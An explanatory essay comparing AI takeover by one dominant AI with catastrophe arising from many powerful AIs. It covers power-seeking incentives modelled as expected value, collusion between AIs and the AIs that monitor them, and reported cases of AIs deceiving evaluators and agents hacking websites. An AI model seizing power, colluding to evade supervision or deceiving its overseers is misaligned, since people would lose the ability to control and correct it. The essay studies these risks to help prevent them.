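# One dominant AI or many powerful AIs: which route to catastrophe is harder to prevent?

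## The two routes and what it means to compare their difficulty

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) describe two broad ways humanity could lose control of its future. In the older and better-known account, a single AI system becomes so much more capable than everything else that it can take over the world alone. In the other, many powerful AIs exist at once and none dominates, but together they leave humanity unable to withstand a takeover, a conflict or a collapse.

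The two accounts imply different policies. Anyone who fears one dominant AI has reason to want several strong ones as a counterweight, but a society that relies on several strong AIs is exposed to all of them. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the world may well avoid a single dominant AI, but only with the labour of other powerful AIs. He expects exposure to several strong AIs to be much harder to avoid, and treats the difficulty of then escaping disaster as a separate question. Comparing the two routes therefore requires a clear definition of "harder", and of a few other terms first.

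### Agents, goals and power

Most of the systems at issue are AI agents, which pursue goals with little or no human oversight. An agent makes a plan, uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and may hand parts of the job to other agents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would be vastly better than people in every area. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), argues that an AI could be dangerous well short of superintelligence. It would need only certain crucial capabilities, such as skill at social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, and how much skill is enough depends on how good the world's defences are.

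An AI is misaligned when it tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. This can happen because the goal developers set poorly represents the one they had in mind. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. An AI can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. Outside the laboratory, misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and other companies, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

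The usual explanation for why misalignment would lead an AI to seek control is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals share the same useful means. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent tasked with helping a company grow over the next five years. More money, more computers, wider access and staying switched on would all serve that goal. Much the same things would help an agent tasked with curing a disease. Power-seeking here means an AI's attempt to gain or keep power in ways its developers and users did not intend.

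Carlsmith thinks that people often leave this idea too vague, and adds conditions. The agent has to act on plans, and it has to care about outcomes far enough ahead to benefit from the power it gains. An agent that only wants to finish a piece of code in the next ten minutes would gain little by stealing computers. Seeking power must also be worthwhile overall. Carlsmith compares the agent to an employee who has a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million from her company. She weighs the money against her satisfaction with the job, her reluctance to lie and steal, the prospect of living on the run, and the risk of being caught by the police. She has a reason to steal but may have stronger reasons not to. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AIs will tend to seek power, but *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes that the proofs establish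 this.

### Takeoff and the size of a lead

Whether one AI could leave all others behind depends partly on takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". This process is now called recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term broadly, to include cases where AI merely speeds up progress by some multiple and cases where the gains soon taper off.

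*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes different ways of measuring the speed of takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Even this slow takeoff involves rapid growth, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year.

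Takeoff speed matters because it determines how large a lead a given lag time produces. Lag time is how long the second most advanced AI trails the first. With a lag of six months, the leader in a twenty-year takeoff with even progress is never ahead by more than a fortieth of the whole process, but in a three-day takeoff it finishes almost six months before the runner-up starts.

### Five AIs and a country's networks

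An example helps distinguish the two routes. A country hands the defence of its computer networks to five AIs from five developers. One guards the electricity grid, one the banks, one the hospitals, one the telephone and internet carriers, and one the government's own systems. The country has good reason to do this, because its attackers have AIs too, and a superintelligent hacker might call for a superintelligent defender, as Carlsmith observed in an earlier essay, *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. Each AI needs the authority to install software, cut connections and lock out users, and could use that authority to do great damage. Each also checks changes that the others make. In this example, taking over the country stands for taking over the world.

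In the single-AI route, one AI gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Some writers on security apply the phrase to states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), for instance, discusses the claim that a country that alone had powerful AI could secure its preferred outcomes indefinitely. Here the advantage always belongs to the AI itself. In the example, the AI at the carriers might improve so fast that the other four AIs and every human engineer together could no longer stop it. It would be following the single-AI route if it then took over the country without help from any other AI.

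Software is easy to copy, which blurs the line between one AI and several. Carlsmith suggests treating each copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) as a separate AI, but would still call it a single AI's takeover if one copy escaped, multiplied and took over along with its duplicates. How easily the systems can coordinate, whether they share goals, and how likely they are to be misaligned together matter more than whether we call them one AI or several. In these respects, copies of one model are usually more like a single agent than rival models are.

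An AI can also do enormous harm without being able to rule. Sotala calls this a major strategic advantage, meaning enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe is serious damage on a global scale and ten million deaths or more. Each of the five AIs has a similar advantage on the scale of one country. Sotala argues that such an AI might act early if it expects a rival to move first, because a slim chance of success now can be better than a slimmer one later. Suppose the grid AI blacks out the country in midwinter and engineers then shut the AI down. Many people die, but no AI has taken over, so this is not the single-AI route. It becomes part of the many-AI route if other AIs exploit the disorder, or if the country has lost the ability it once had to recover from such a blow.

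The many-AI route has three forms, and coordinated power-seeking is the one closest to an ordinary conspiracy. For example, the AI at the banks widens its own access, and the AI in the government's systems, whose job includes checking such changes, recognises the problem but approves them anyway. Carlsmith counts this as coordination even if the two never exchange a message, as long as each acts on a correct guess about the other. They don't need to share a goal either, because they could strike a bargain, although each would then get a smaller share of the gains.

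Several AIs might instead seek power separately. The AI at the grid stops obeying its operators, who turn for help to the AI at the carriers and find that it has also stopped taking instructions, for its own purposes. The two AIs may even be fighting each other. Carlsmith points out that timing matters, because people may have regained full control of one AI before they face the next if the rebellions come six months apart, but have little chance of doing so if the gap is a few days.

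Separate failures could still happen at the same time. A war or a natural disaster might make a grab for power more promising for every AI at once, and one AI's open rebellion might prompt the others to rebel. Several AIs can also fail together without communicating, because of a shared cause such as similar training. This is correlated failure, and it weakens the obvious advantage of having five developers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that having many safety techniques adds no protection if they all fail in exactly the same circumstances.

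In the remaining form, society loses resilience even though no AI seeks power. Resilience is the capacity of a society and its institutions to absorb a shock, correct errors and recover. Suppose all five AIs do their work faultlessly for ten years. The engineers who could run the networks by hand retire and nobody replaces them, and the five developers move their AIs into the same few data centres to save money. Then a flood shuts down the data centres. The grid, the banks and the hospitals fail within hours of one another, and no one remembers how to restart them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the term "accumulative hypothesis" for the general idea that many smaller disruptions can weaken a society until some trigger brings it down.

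*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, the country in the flood example has lost control of its hospitals, even though no AI has taken control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a slower version, in which competition and failures of coordination lead people to hand more and more decisions to AIs until institutions no longer respond to human feedback, even though each AI behaves as its user intended. So if developers solved misalignment completely, the single-AI route and both power-seeking forms of the many-AI route would close, but erosion would remain possible.

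### Becoming vulnerable and coming to harm

Tractability means how hard a risk is to reduce. For either route, that depends on how hard it is to avoid becoming vulnerable and, once vulnerable, how hard it is to avoid the catastrophe.

Global vulnerability, following Carlsmith, is a condition in which humanity keeps its power only if AIs refrain from seeking it or active efforts to restrict them succeed. The five-AI country reaches its own version of this condition once some or all of its AIs would, without such efforts, have a real chance of taking over if they tried. This can happen without anyone noticing, and the networks may run smoothly for decades afterwards. The definition fits erosion less well, because no AI has to refrain from anything in that case. The equivalent condition for erosion is that society could now collapse from a shock it would once have absorbed.

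Vulnerability on its own is a poor guide to danger. Carlsmith imagines a small scientific experiment next to a supervolcano. If the scientists are wrong that the experiment is safe, nobody will get to learn from the mistake, but they may have excellent grounds for thinking it safe. Carlsmith also raises a closer parallel from human politics. No individual today could take over the world alone, but various groups of people could perhaps take over their own countries if they acted together. Armies are the obvious example, yet most countries keep one, and in most years most of those countries have no coup. They live with the vulnerability because soldiers have scruples, are bound by laws, face rival commanders and have something to lose. It is an open question how many of these restraints would carry over to AIs.

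Let *v* be the probability that the world becomes vulnerable by a given route, and *c* the probability that catastrophe follows if it does. The probability of catastrophe by that route is then *v* × *c*. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how *v* and *c* combine.

| Case | Becoming vulnerable (*v*) | Catastrophe once vulnerable (*c*) | Catastrophe (*v* × *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-AI route | 20% | 50% | 10% |
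| Many-AI route, failures mostly separate | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Many-AI route, failures often shared | 80% | 25% | 20% |

When failures are separate, the many-AI condition is harder to avoid than the single-AI condition because it is four times as likely to arise, but it is less dangerous because it leads to catastrophe less than half as often. When failures are shared, the many-AI condition is both harder to avoid and more dangerous than the single-AI condition.

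There is some reason to expect *c* to be lower when a takeover needs many AIs. A single AI with a decisive strategic advantage need only try to take over, so it has little reason to fear failure. It also has so many paths open to it that it can probably find one that avoids any inhibitions it learned in training. A coordinated takeover requires several AIs to be misaligned, able to coordinate, and better off if they do, while an uncoordinated one requires enough AIs to go wrong around the same time. But Carlsmith also notes that if a group of AIs could coordinate and win easily, fear of failure would restrain its members no more than it restrains a lone AI. Whether *c* is lower, and by how much, depends on how independent the AIs are.

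The same arithmetic bears on where to direct effort. Cutting *v* by ten percentage points lowers the chance of catastrophe by five points in the single-AI case, but by only half a point in the many-AI case with separate failures. The table leaves out how hard each cut would be to make and the effect that measures against one route may well have on the other. For example, if the country brings in a sixth AI to watch the other five, a takeover by any one of them becomes less likely, but the country then depends on an additional powerful system.

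### Evidence about events that have never happened

No one can estimate *v* or *c* by counting past AI takeovers. Arguments can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumption two people disagree about, but not whether that assumption is true. Formal models can show how much an answer changes with the lag time or the correlation between failures, but somebody has to supply the starting figures, and Kasirzadeh warns that data for unprecedented risks are scarce or unreliable. Researchers can provoke and repeat failures in experiments, but only with current AIs and with little at stake. The stakes are real when researchers observe companies and deployed systems, but they can learn only from failures that someone noticed and that society survived. Experts can weigh all of this together, but none has a record of past successes on such questions to show who should be trusted.

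## The argument that restraining one AI depends on other powerful AIs

Carlsmith developed this argument in a 2024 essay on what AI safety researchers call the "first critical try" and in his 2025 essay on power-seeking. The worry is that people must get a powerful AI's motives right the first time, because after a bad enough mistake nobody could try again. Taken literally, that description also fits the harmless experiment beside the supervolcano. People also sometimes succeed at very hard things on the first attempt, such as the moon landing, because they can practise under similar conditions with less at stake. The worry is serious when failure is fairly likely and practice teaches too little. Carlsmith therefore asked when human survival would first depend on what AIs choose to do rather than on what they are unable to do. His answer varies with the number of AIs a takeover would need.

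### Four kinds of advantage

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over the world without help from any other AI. This is the decisive strategic advantage of the single-AI route. Several AIs have a coordination advantage if they can act together and would succeed by doing so. They have a short-term correlation advantage if all of them seeking power separately within a fairly short time would cause humanity to lose control. They have a long-term correlation advantage if this would happen even with their attempts spread over a fairly long time. Carlsmith admits that "advantage" is a stretch when the AIs act separately, since they have no common strategy.

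| Advantage | How hard Carlsmith thinks it is to avoid | What disaster then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI | One AI tries to take over |
| Coordination | Harder, because other AIs probably help to prevent unilateral advantages | All the AIs in the group try, and they coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Harder still, because blocking coordination does not remove it | All the AIs in the group seek power within a short period |
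| Long-term correlation | Easier than short-term correlation, because people have time to correct each attempt | All the AIs in the group seek power within a long period |

Broadly, the harder a vulnerability is to avoid, the more has to go wrong before it leads to disaster. Almost any heavily automated economy is vulnerable to all its AIs rebelling in the same second, because people might well be unable to recover. But without coordination, that would take an absurd coincidence. Rebellions within days or weeks of each other would take less of a coincidence, and Carlsmith is more concerned about them. A society that could be ruined by rebellions many months apart must be very bad at repairing itself. Fewer societies should be that fragile, but any that are would be in more danger, because the rebellions would hardly need to coincide.

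A takeover attempt also has only some probability of success, so there may be no single point at which an AI gains an advantage. Carlsmith suggests that there could instead be a succession of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last. Getting safely past one of them would not end the risk, because a more capable one could follow.

### From one agent to several

Suppose a developer builds Agent A, an AI that far surpasses people at planning, hacking and persuasion. The argument's first premise is that, beyond some level of ability, only other powerful AI agents can keep Agent A from gaining a unilateral advantage. Carlsmith gives examples from cybersecurity, oversight and war.

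In cybersecurity, Agent A might find holes in a company's servers faster than engineers can close them. The company gives the repairs to Agent B, which needs permission to rewrite the software on every machine. In oversight, Agent A might run a laboratory and propose thousands of experiments whose purpose no scientist can follow. The laboratory asks Agent C to read the proposals, and from then on relies on its opinion. In war, if an enemy puts AIs in command of its drones, a state's human officers may react too slowly, and the state may put Agent D in command of its own drones.

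Each measure gives another agent the means to oppose Agent A. By the end, the four agents control the servers, the laboratory and the weapons. If Agent A misbehaves, people can turn to the other three, but no agent is left to help them if all four act together or if each stops following instructions for its own reasons. People have avoided a unilateral advantage by creating the conditions for a coordination advantage, a correlation advantage or both.

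This is why Carlsmith expects the many-AI condition to be harder to avoid. The helpers don't need to be as capable as Agent A, since a large enough group of agents somewhat below superintelligence would leave people vulnerable in the same way.

Carlsmith's hope of avoiding a single dominant AI rests on a scenario in which weaker AIs have already been reshaping the world for some time when the first superintelligence arrives. Some would work at the company that built it, where earlier generations would have improved security, attacked the monitoring system to find its flaws, and perhaps remained in use to monitor the superintelligence. Others would belong to rival developers and would also be improving quickly. He also doubts that one superintelligence would necessarily overpower a great many fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat smarter than people.

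In a footnote, Carlsmith considers a minimal superintelligence, one that only just counts as vastly better than people in every field, and imagines developers trying to contain it with the best defences of 2025. His best guess is that it could break out easily and would then have several plausible ways to take over. So without defences built by these weaker AIs, he would expect the single-AI condition to be hard to avoid as well.

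*Option control*, a draft by Carlsmith that his later essays have largely superseded, contains a stronger version of the claim, that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith calls this "worryingly plausible" but not obvious. The dependence argument doesn't rely on this stronger version, because it requires only enough powerful agents of some kind.

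### Which kind of vulnerability

Carlsmith's vulnerability conditions differ in how much is at stake and how likely an attempt is to succeed. A local vulnerability lets an AI misbehave with little risk that humanity loses control. For example, an AI might be able to trick its developers into leaving its values unchanged during training but be unable to escape from their computers. The vulnerability is global if the AI could also escape and would then have a real chance of taking over the world.

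Power-seeking is "easy" in Carlsmith's sense if an attempt would very probably succeed, and "non-easy" if it has a real chance but could well fail. People tend to say that an AI "can" take over in both cases. A person may be able to rob the local chemist's shop and get away with it, but how hard that is still affects whether it is worth trying.

Vulnerability also has a broad and a narrow sense, and this distinction matters more for comparing the two routes. In the broad sense, people are vulnerable if an AI that nobody tried to restrict would have a real chance of taking over. A company that blocks every escape attempt is still vulnerable in this sense. In the narrow sense, which Carlsmith calls vulnerability to motivations, people are vulnerable if they accept that the restrictions might fail and rely at least partly on the AI not wanting to break them.

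By the broad standard, the single-AI condition is also hard to avoid. A superintelligence in a well-guarded data centre meets the condition if the guards are all that prevents a takeover, and Carlsmith calls this situation "already a scary type of vulnerability". By the narrow standard, a single dominant AI looks easier to avoid, but so does the many-AI condition, since developers might succeed in monitoring their AIs and keeping them apart. Some of the apparent difference in how hard the two routes are to avoid therefore disappears when the same standard applies to both.

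Part of the argument holds even by the narrow standard. If Agents B, C and D restrict Agent A, something must also restrict B, C and D. If people cannot, the agents must restrict one another, which works only as long as they do not collude or go wrong together. People would then be relying on the group's motives, even if they no longer relied on any single agent's.

### How many AIs are there?

Carlsmith used to count AIs by a more complicated rule than he does now. He treated running copies as one agent if they shared a history and worked for the same outcomes in the world, whoever benefited. The shared history could include updated versions of a model and new AIs it had trained to have its goals. Under this rule, an altruist's clones would be one agent, but a selfish person's clones would be different agents because each would want things for itself. Two friends with the same altruistic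 values would be two agents because they have separate histories.

His newer rule treats each copy of the weights as a separate AI. Even he finds this slightly odd, because a single conversation with a chatbot may draw on several copies and still feel like dealing with one agent.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, all with the same goals, and any 500 of them could take over the world by acting together. Under the old rule they count as one AI with a unilateral advantage, while under the new rule they count as 500 AIs with a coordination advantage. The situation is the same, but the new rule moves it from the single-AI route to the many-AI route, which makes the many-AI condition look harder to avoid.

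The old rule is more useful for comparing the routes. The dependence argument assumes that some AIs might stay loyal when Agent A does not, and a copy of Agent A is less likely to stay loyal than a rival developer's model. But even copies might not act together, because they might meet different circumstances, turn out to be selfish, or be unable to communicate without being detected.

Counting the AIs involved becomes even harder if an AI has to build its own successors. Carlsmith thinks that a superintelligence might have to train new AIs that differ from it in important ways to keep improving at a competitive pace. Its takeover would then depend on whether those successors cooperated, so a scenario that starts with a single AI could come to involve coordination among several.

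### Why an easy takeover simplifies the argument

An AI that might be able to seize power faces much the same choice as the employee tempted to steal from her company. Carlsmith does not assume that AIs maximise expected value strictly, but a simple formula captures the main idea. Let *p* be the probability that the attempt succeeds, *G* the value the AI places on the power it would gain, *K* its reluctance to do what success requires (such as lying or killing), *L* its dislike of failing, and *S* its satisfaction with carrying on as normal. The AI has reason to try if

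*p* × (*G* − *K*) − (1 − *p*) × *L* > *S*.

In an invented example, *G* is 100, *K* is 20, *L* is 50 and *S* is 30. If the AI's chance of success is 50%, the left side is 15, which is less than 30, so the AI carries on as normal. At 99%, the left side is almost 79, and the AI has a strong reason to try. The two sides are equal at about 62%.

When a takeover is easy and many paths lead to it, *L* hardly matters and *K* is close to zero, because the AI can choose a path it does not mind. The condition for trying is then roughly that *G* is greater than *S*. With *p* at 99% and *K* at zero, the AI in the example would try even if it valued the prize at only 31. Bostrom's well-known illustration is an AI that is given the task of making a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded.

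Writers who assumed a decisive strategic advantage could therefore say little about an AI's other motives and still expect it to seize power. Without that assumption, they have to show that the appeal of power outweighs everything else the AI cares about. Carlsmith thinks the classic literature tends to neglect this argument, and says he somewhat neglected it too in his 2021 report on power-seeking. An AI with ordinary training might not want a 1% chance of ruling the world if the attempt involved a great deal of theft and murder, even if ruling would serve one of its long-term goals.

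An AI with a high chance of taking over usually has many ways to do it, but Carlsmith notes that these are separate properties. Developers might close off most of those paths at once if they could reliably make the AI averse to lying, manipulation, hacking and anything its overseers would immediately object to. His argument about an easy takeover assumes that they cannot.

Even when a group of AIs could win easily, having to share the world can deter some of them from joining, depending on their goals. If five AIs each valued the whole world at 100, a fifth of it at 20, and carrying on as normal at 30, none would join for an equal share, even if victory were certain. An AI with modest wants might value a fifth almost as much as the whole, and would then join.

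### Substitutes for powerful agents

People would not need Agents B, C and D if something else could restrain Agent A. One possibility is AI that is not an agent, or that cares only about the next few minutes. Carlsmith points out that searching code for hidden entry points and judging whether a proposed action looks suspicious don't seem to require long-term goals. In the cybersecurity and oversight examples, a system closer to a virus scanner than to an employee might handle many of the tasks. The military example looks harder, because defending against an enemy over weeks or months involves planning.

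Tools that people can verify for themselves are another option. If engineers can prove that a piece of software meets its specification, it matters much less whether the program that wrote it was trustworthy. But the proof covers only what is in the specification, and it does not stop Agent A from persuading an employee to give it access.

Humans also start with most of the world's infrastructure and institutions, and better technology may improve human abilities. Carlsmith even counts accurate software emulations of human brains as human for this purpose. Some contests may also favour the defender so strongly that weaker minds can restrain stronger ones, as a locked cell can hold a prisoner who is cleverer than the guard.

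In his September 2025 essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith doubts that these substitutes would be enough against a full superintelligence, because it could use plans that people would never have thought of and would not recognise while they were under way. He therefore expects that people will need superhuman help to block such plans, but that help does not have to come from the same kind of agent. He distinguishes trusted labour from untrusted labour. Labour is trusted if people can assume that whoever supplies it is not secretly working against them, as with human workers or an AI too weak to scheme, such as GPT-4. Labour from a second copy of the AI under supervision is untrusted.

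If people can combine enough trusted labour to supervise a superintelligence, they will still rely on AI, but not on AIs that might conspire against them, so the worrying version of the dependence argument's first step fails. The problem returns if they have to use untrusted labour, because a superintelligence may also find superhuman ways to collude with its supervisors. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted AIs to supervise it "an extremely dicey game".

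In a footnote to *Option control*, Carlsmith expresses some hope that a large amount of almost-superintelligent labour could substitute for a smaller amount of fully superintelligent labour. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, which would help the supervisors, though he allows that the attacker might still have the advantage. If this worked, it would refute the claim that only a superintelligent agent can stop another. But restraining one AI would still depend on other powerful AIs if the supervisors were themselves agents that could take over as a group.

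Timing also matters. *AI for AI safety*, also by Carlsmith, describes a "sweet spot", a period when AIs can greatly strengthen society's defences but cannot yet disempower humanity. Carlsmith is unsure that people will be able to benefit from such a period, especially for long. Carlsmith also warns that AIs will probably have uneven abilities, so one that is about as capable as a person overall could still devise a plan that no person would detect.

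Even if a substitute such as a virus scanner could contain Agent A, companies and armies may give other agents power simply because those agents are useful. Carlsmith's 2024 essay allowed for this, since it imagined superintelligent agents spread through important parts of the economy and the armed forces. Ordinary use could therefore lead to the many-AI condition, as could dependence on AIs for protection. To avoid the condition, people would have to choose substitutes even where an agent did the job better or more cheaply.

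### Dependence without coordination

Carlsmith acknowledged in 2024 that even if Agent A can be contained only with the help of Agents B, C and D, the four may not be able to coordinate. They might need to communicate in ways that people could not observe or understand, and might have no way to do so. *Option control* gives the example of an AI that fixes security flaws at a biology laboratory in Indonesia and a superintelligence on a server farm run by OpenAI. Direct collusion between the two may be comparatively unrealistic.

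Anyone predicting a coordinated takeover also has to explain why the AIs would ally only with each other instead of joining a coalition that left humans a real share of power. Carlsmith gives the example of a man called Bob, whose belongings a large enough group of psychopaths could steal, though in practice they don't. This is partly because of the law and some scruples, but the psychopaths would also have to organise themselves, each would get only a small share, and they have no reason to target Bob in particular.

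Keeping AIs apart is therefore a useful defence, and Carlsmith thinks it is neglected. He expects it to work best against AIs only somewhat more capable than people, and thinks it might be quite difficult to stop very powerful AIs from coordinating if they wanted to. But AIs that cannot plot together may also be unable to warn one another. In the five-AI country, an AI at the banks that detects an intrusion could not alert the AI at the grid. Keeping AIs apart also doesn't protect against AIs that go wrong separately, so a society that had ruled out every conspiracy could still have a short-term correlation problem.

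### When a fast takeoff reverses the order

The dependence argument shows that people who avoid one danger are likely to face the other, but not which danger is more likely. Let *u* be the probability that some AI gains a unilateral advantage, and *d* the probability that, if none does, the reason is that people depend on a group of powerful AIs that could together disempower them. The probability of the many-AI condition is then at least *d* × (1 − *u*).

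If *d* is 90% and *u* is 20%, that comes to at least 72%, and the many-AI condition is much harder to avoid than the single-AI condition. Once *u* passes about 47%, the single-AI condition could be the harder one to avoid. At 60%, for example, the minimum falls to 36%. The true figures could be higher than these minimums, because the world might be vulnerable to several AIs before one of them pulled ahead, or might become vulnerable to several through ordinary use. Even so, Carlsmith's ranking depends on his judgement that *u* is fairly low as well as on the dependence argument.

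The possibility of a fast takeoff is the main reason to doubt that judgement. Carlsmith himself finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI abilities rose extremely quickly, since other AIs might be too far behind to restrain it. Suppose that *u* is 80% in a fast takeoff and 10% otherwise. Then *u* exceeds 47% overall if the probability of a fast takeoff is above about 53%. Two people who agree about every step of the dependence argument could therefore rank the routes differently if they disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is.

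In a very simple model, each developer's AI improves ever faster as it becomes more capable, so any small lead eventually becomes enormous. Carlsmith doubts that the model holds under practical constraints. He also questions whether even successful self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage if slightly weaker AIs supervised the process and other developers were still advancing.

A reader who replied to Carlsmith online gave another reason to expect several contenders. The reader argued that companies and armies will use AIs against one another from the start, and that long before a fast takeoff is possible, these rivals will be watching for any AI that tries to pull ahead. That makes a takeover by one AI less likely. But the reader also expected such a militarised world to move too fast for people to understand or shape, which leads to the same trade-off Carlsmith describes.

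Readers of Carlsmith's series introduction disagreed about whether a world of many AIs that began safe would stay safe. One argued that competition would gradually favour AIs that put their own expansion ahead of human welfare. Another thought that a single dominant AI could at least check its successors carefully enough to keep its values stable for a very long time, while competition would gradually destabilise a world of many. A third saw no reason why AIs that cared about people would lose, especially if they started with an advantage and cooperated against the ruthless ones. None of them offered evidence, but the exchange suggests a possibility that the four kinds of advantage leave out, which is that good values might be stable in one dominant AI but not in several.

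The remaining way to escape the dilemma is to delay building Agent A or never build it. In his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that people should at least be able to slow down when safety requires it. (Carlsmith works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) One of his main concerns is that many international versions of restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. That could affect how the two routes compare, because rival projects were one of his reasons for doubting that the first superintelligence would dominate. If an agreement left only one project at the frontier, that project's AI would have no outside competitor.

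A developer that slows down on its own does much less to centralise power. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to work on safety, but only until its rivals catch up. Their AIs would then be about as capable as its own, so the pause would also have made it less likely that one AI could dominate and more likely that several could dominate together.

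## Arguments over whether many AIs would check one another

Several AIs of roughly equal ability might jointly dominate people, or they might check one another. The dependence argument does not settle which, so it does not show how likely catastrophe is once the world relies on such a group. Most arguments on either side use thought experiments, history and simple game theory.

### One gamble or a hundred

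The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. In one future, a single AI defeats all the others, and there is a 10% chance that the winner is on humanity's side. In the other, a large population of superintelligences survives, some cooperating and some competing. By the law of large numbers, about 10% of them will be aligned, so humanity will almost certainly have some advocates. They tentatively conclude that the second future is safer.

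The law of large numbers applies here only if the AIs' outcomes are largely independent, like separate rolls of a die. If they are fully independent and each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is about 41% with five AIs (1 − 0.9⁵), 88% with twenty, and over 99.9% with a hundred.

Having an aligned AI as an advocate does not guarantee that people survive, however. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that people need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, but not how large it must be, and the answer can reverse their conclusion. A single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned offers a 10% chance of safety. With a hundred such AIs, each independent of the others, the chance is nearly 98% if five aligned ones are enough to protect people, but about 0.2% if it takes twenty. A larger population makes the aligned share more predictable, which helps only if that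 share is large enough to protect people.

The number of aligned AIs needed to check the others depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. If any one AI could release a pathogen that nobody can stop, ninety aligned AIs out of a hundred might be too few. But a handful might be able to expose an attack in time if it takes months of visible preparation.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people could gain influence by joining alliances, as small states often do, even if most superintelligences were misaligned. But a small state usually has something its allies want, such as a port, a market or a vote, so the comparison holds only as long as people also have something to offer.

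Having many AIs may also give people more chances to learn. The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote in 2026 that if no AI can dominate, developers can study a flawed first AI and replace it with a better one. He thinks the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors. A few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well. This argument depends on people being able to see what went wrong, and they would learn very little from an AI that hid its misalignment until it was ready to act.

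*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes other dangers of concentrating AI in one project. A single organisation would probably search its AI for flaws less thoroughly than a field of rivals would, so the AI could deceive it more easily. Nuclear-armed states might also attack a project that they expected to take over the world. These are reasons to avoid a single project even if its AI is aligned, though the essay concedes that wide access to advanced AI would also let more people build biological weapons.

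### Why an AI might prefer trade to conquest

The case for many AIs would be much stronger if even misaligned ones had good reason to leave people alone. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that they would, as long as power remains spread out. He notes that wealth among people, revenue among companies and power among nations are all very unequal, yet one party rarely holds as much as 80% of the total. He therefore starts from a low probability that one AI, or one unified group of AIs, could take over the world. Barnett expects critics to call these comparisons weak, and one obvious objection is that an AI might be able to copy itself within hours, which no company or country has ever been able to do.

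His second argument is that conquest may be a bad deal even for an AI that could succeed. War wastes resources and might end in defeat, while an AI that obeys the law could become very rich. In an invented example, an AI and humanity could fight over resources worth 100. The AI would have a 90% chance of winning, but the war would destroy resources worth 20. If they fight, the AI can expect 0.9 × 80, or 72, and humanity can expect 8. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 72 and 92 would leave both sides at least as well off as a war would.

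The same arithmetic shows that this may guarantee people very little. If the AI were 99.9% sure of winning and the war destroyed only 1, people would receive between 0.1 and 1.1. Barnett counters that if people are that weak, the AI has little reason to attack them, just as a billionaire would gain almost nothing by robbing a minimum-wage worker.

He also thinks that AIs would want to preserve the legal system that protects people's property. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty, partly because younger people would wonder whether they would later lose their own. Newer models will similarly overtake today's AIs, so AIs may not want to set a precedent for taking property from those who have been overtaken. People could then live on investments and pensions even if nobody wanted their labour.

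This argument is weakest where it assumes that if AIs need law, they need a law that covers humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, replies that AIs could coordinate among themselves and leave people out. They might jointly build a successor that represents all their goals, or even merge. If AIs could clearly distinguish their own property from human property, robbing people would not threaten any AI's savings.

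Another critic told Barnett that people would have almost no leverage, and that AIs could come to gain more from mining cities for raw materials than from human labour. A reader discussing *AI Rights for Human Safety* argued that people cost more to keep alive than machines cost to run, and that competition alone would not support people if AIs could do every job more cheaply. The reader conceded that growth into space might leave room for everyone.

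*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to reach a conclusion close to Barnett's. It argues that powerful agents often end up cooperating with or avoiding each other, and that misaligned AGI would probably treat people the same way. But this pattern applies to agents that are powerful relative to one another, so it is reassuring only while people remain powerful.

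Barnett seems to accept some of this. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10%, and thought it might be significantly more likely in the very long run. He would leave that later danger for humanity's smarter descendants to solve.

### Whether rivals would collude

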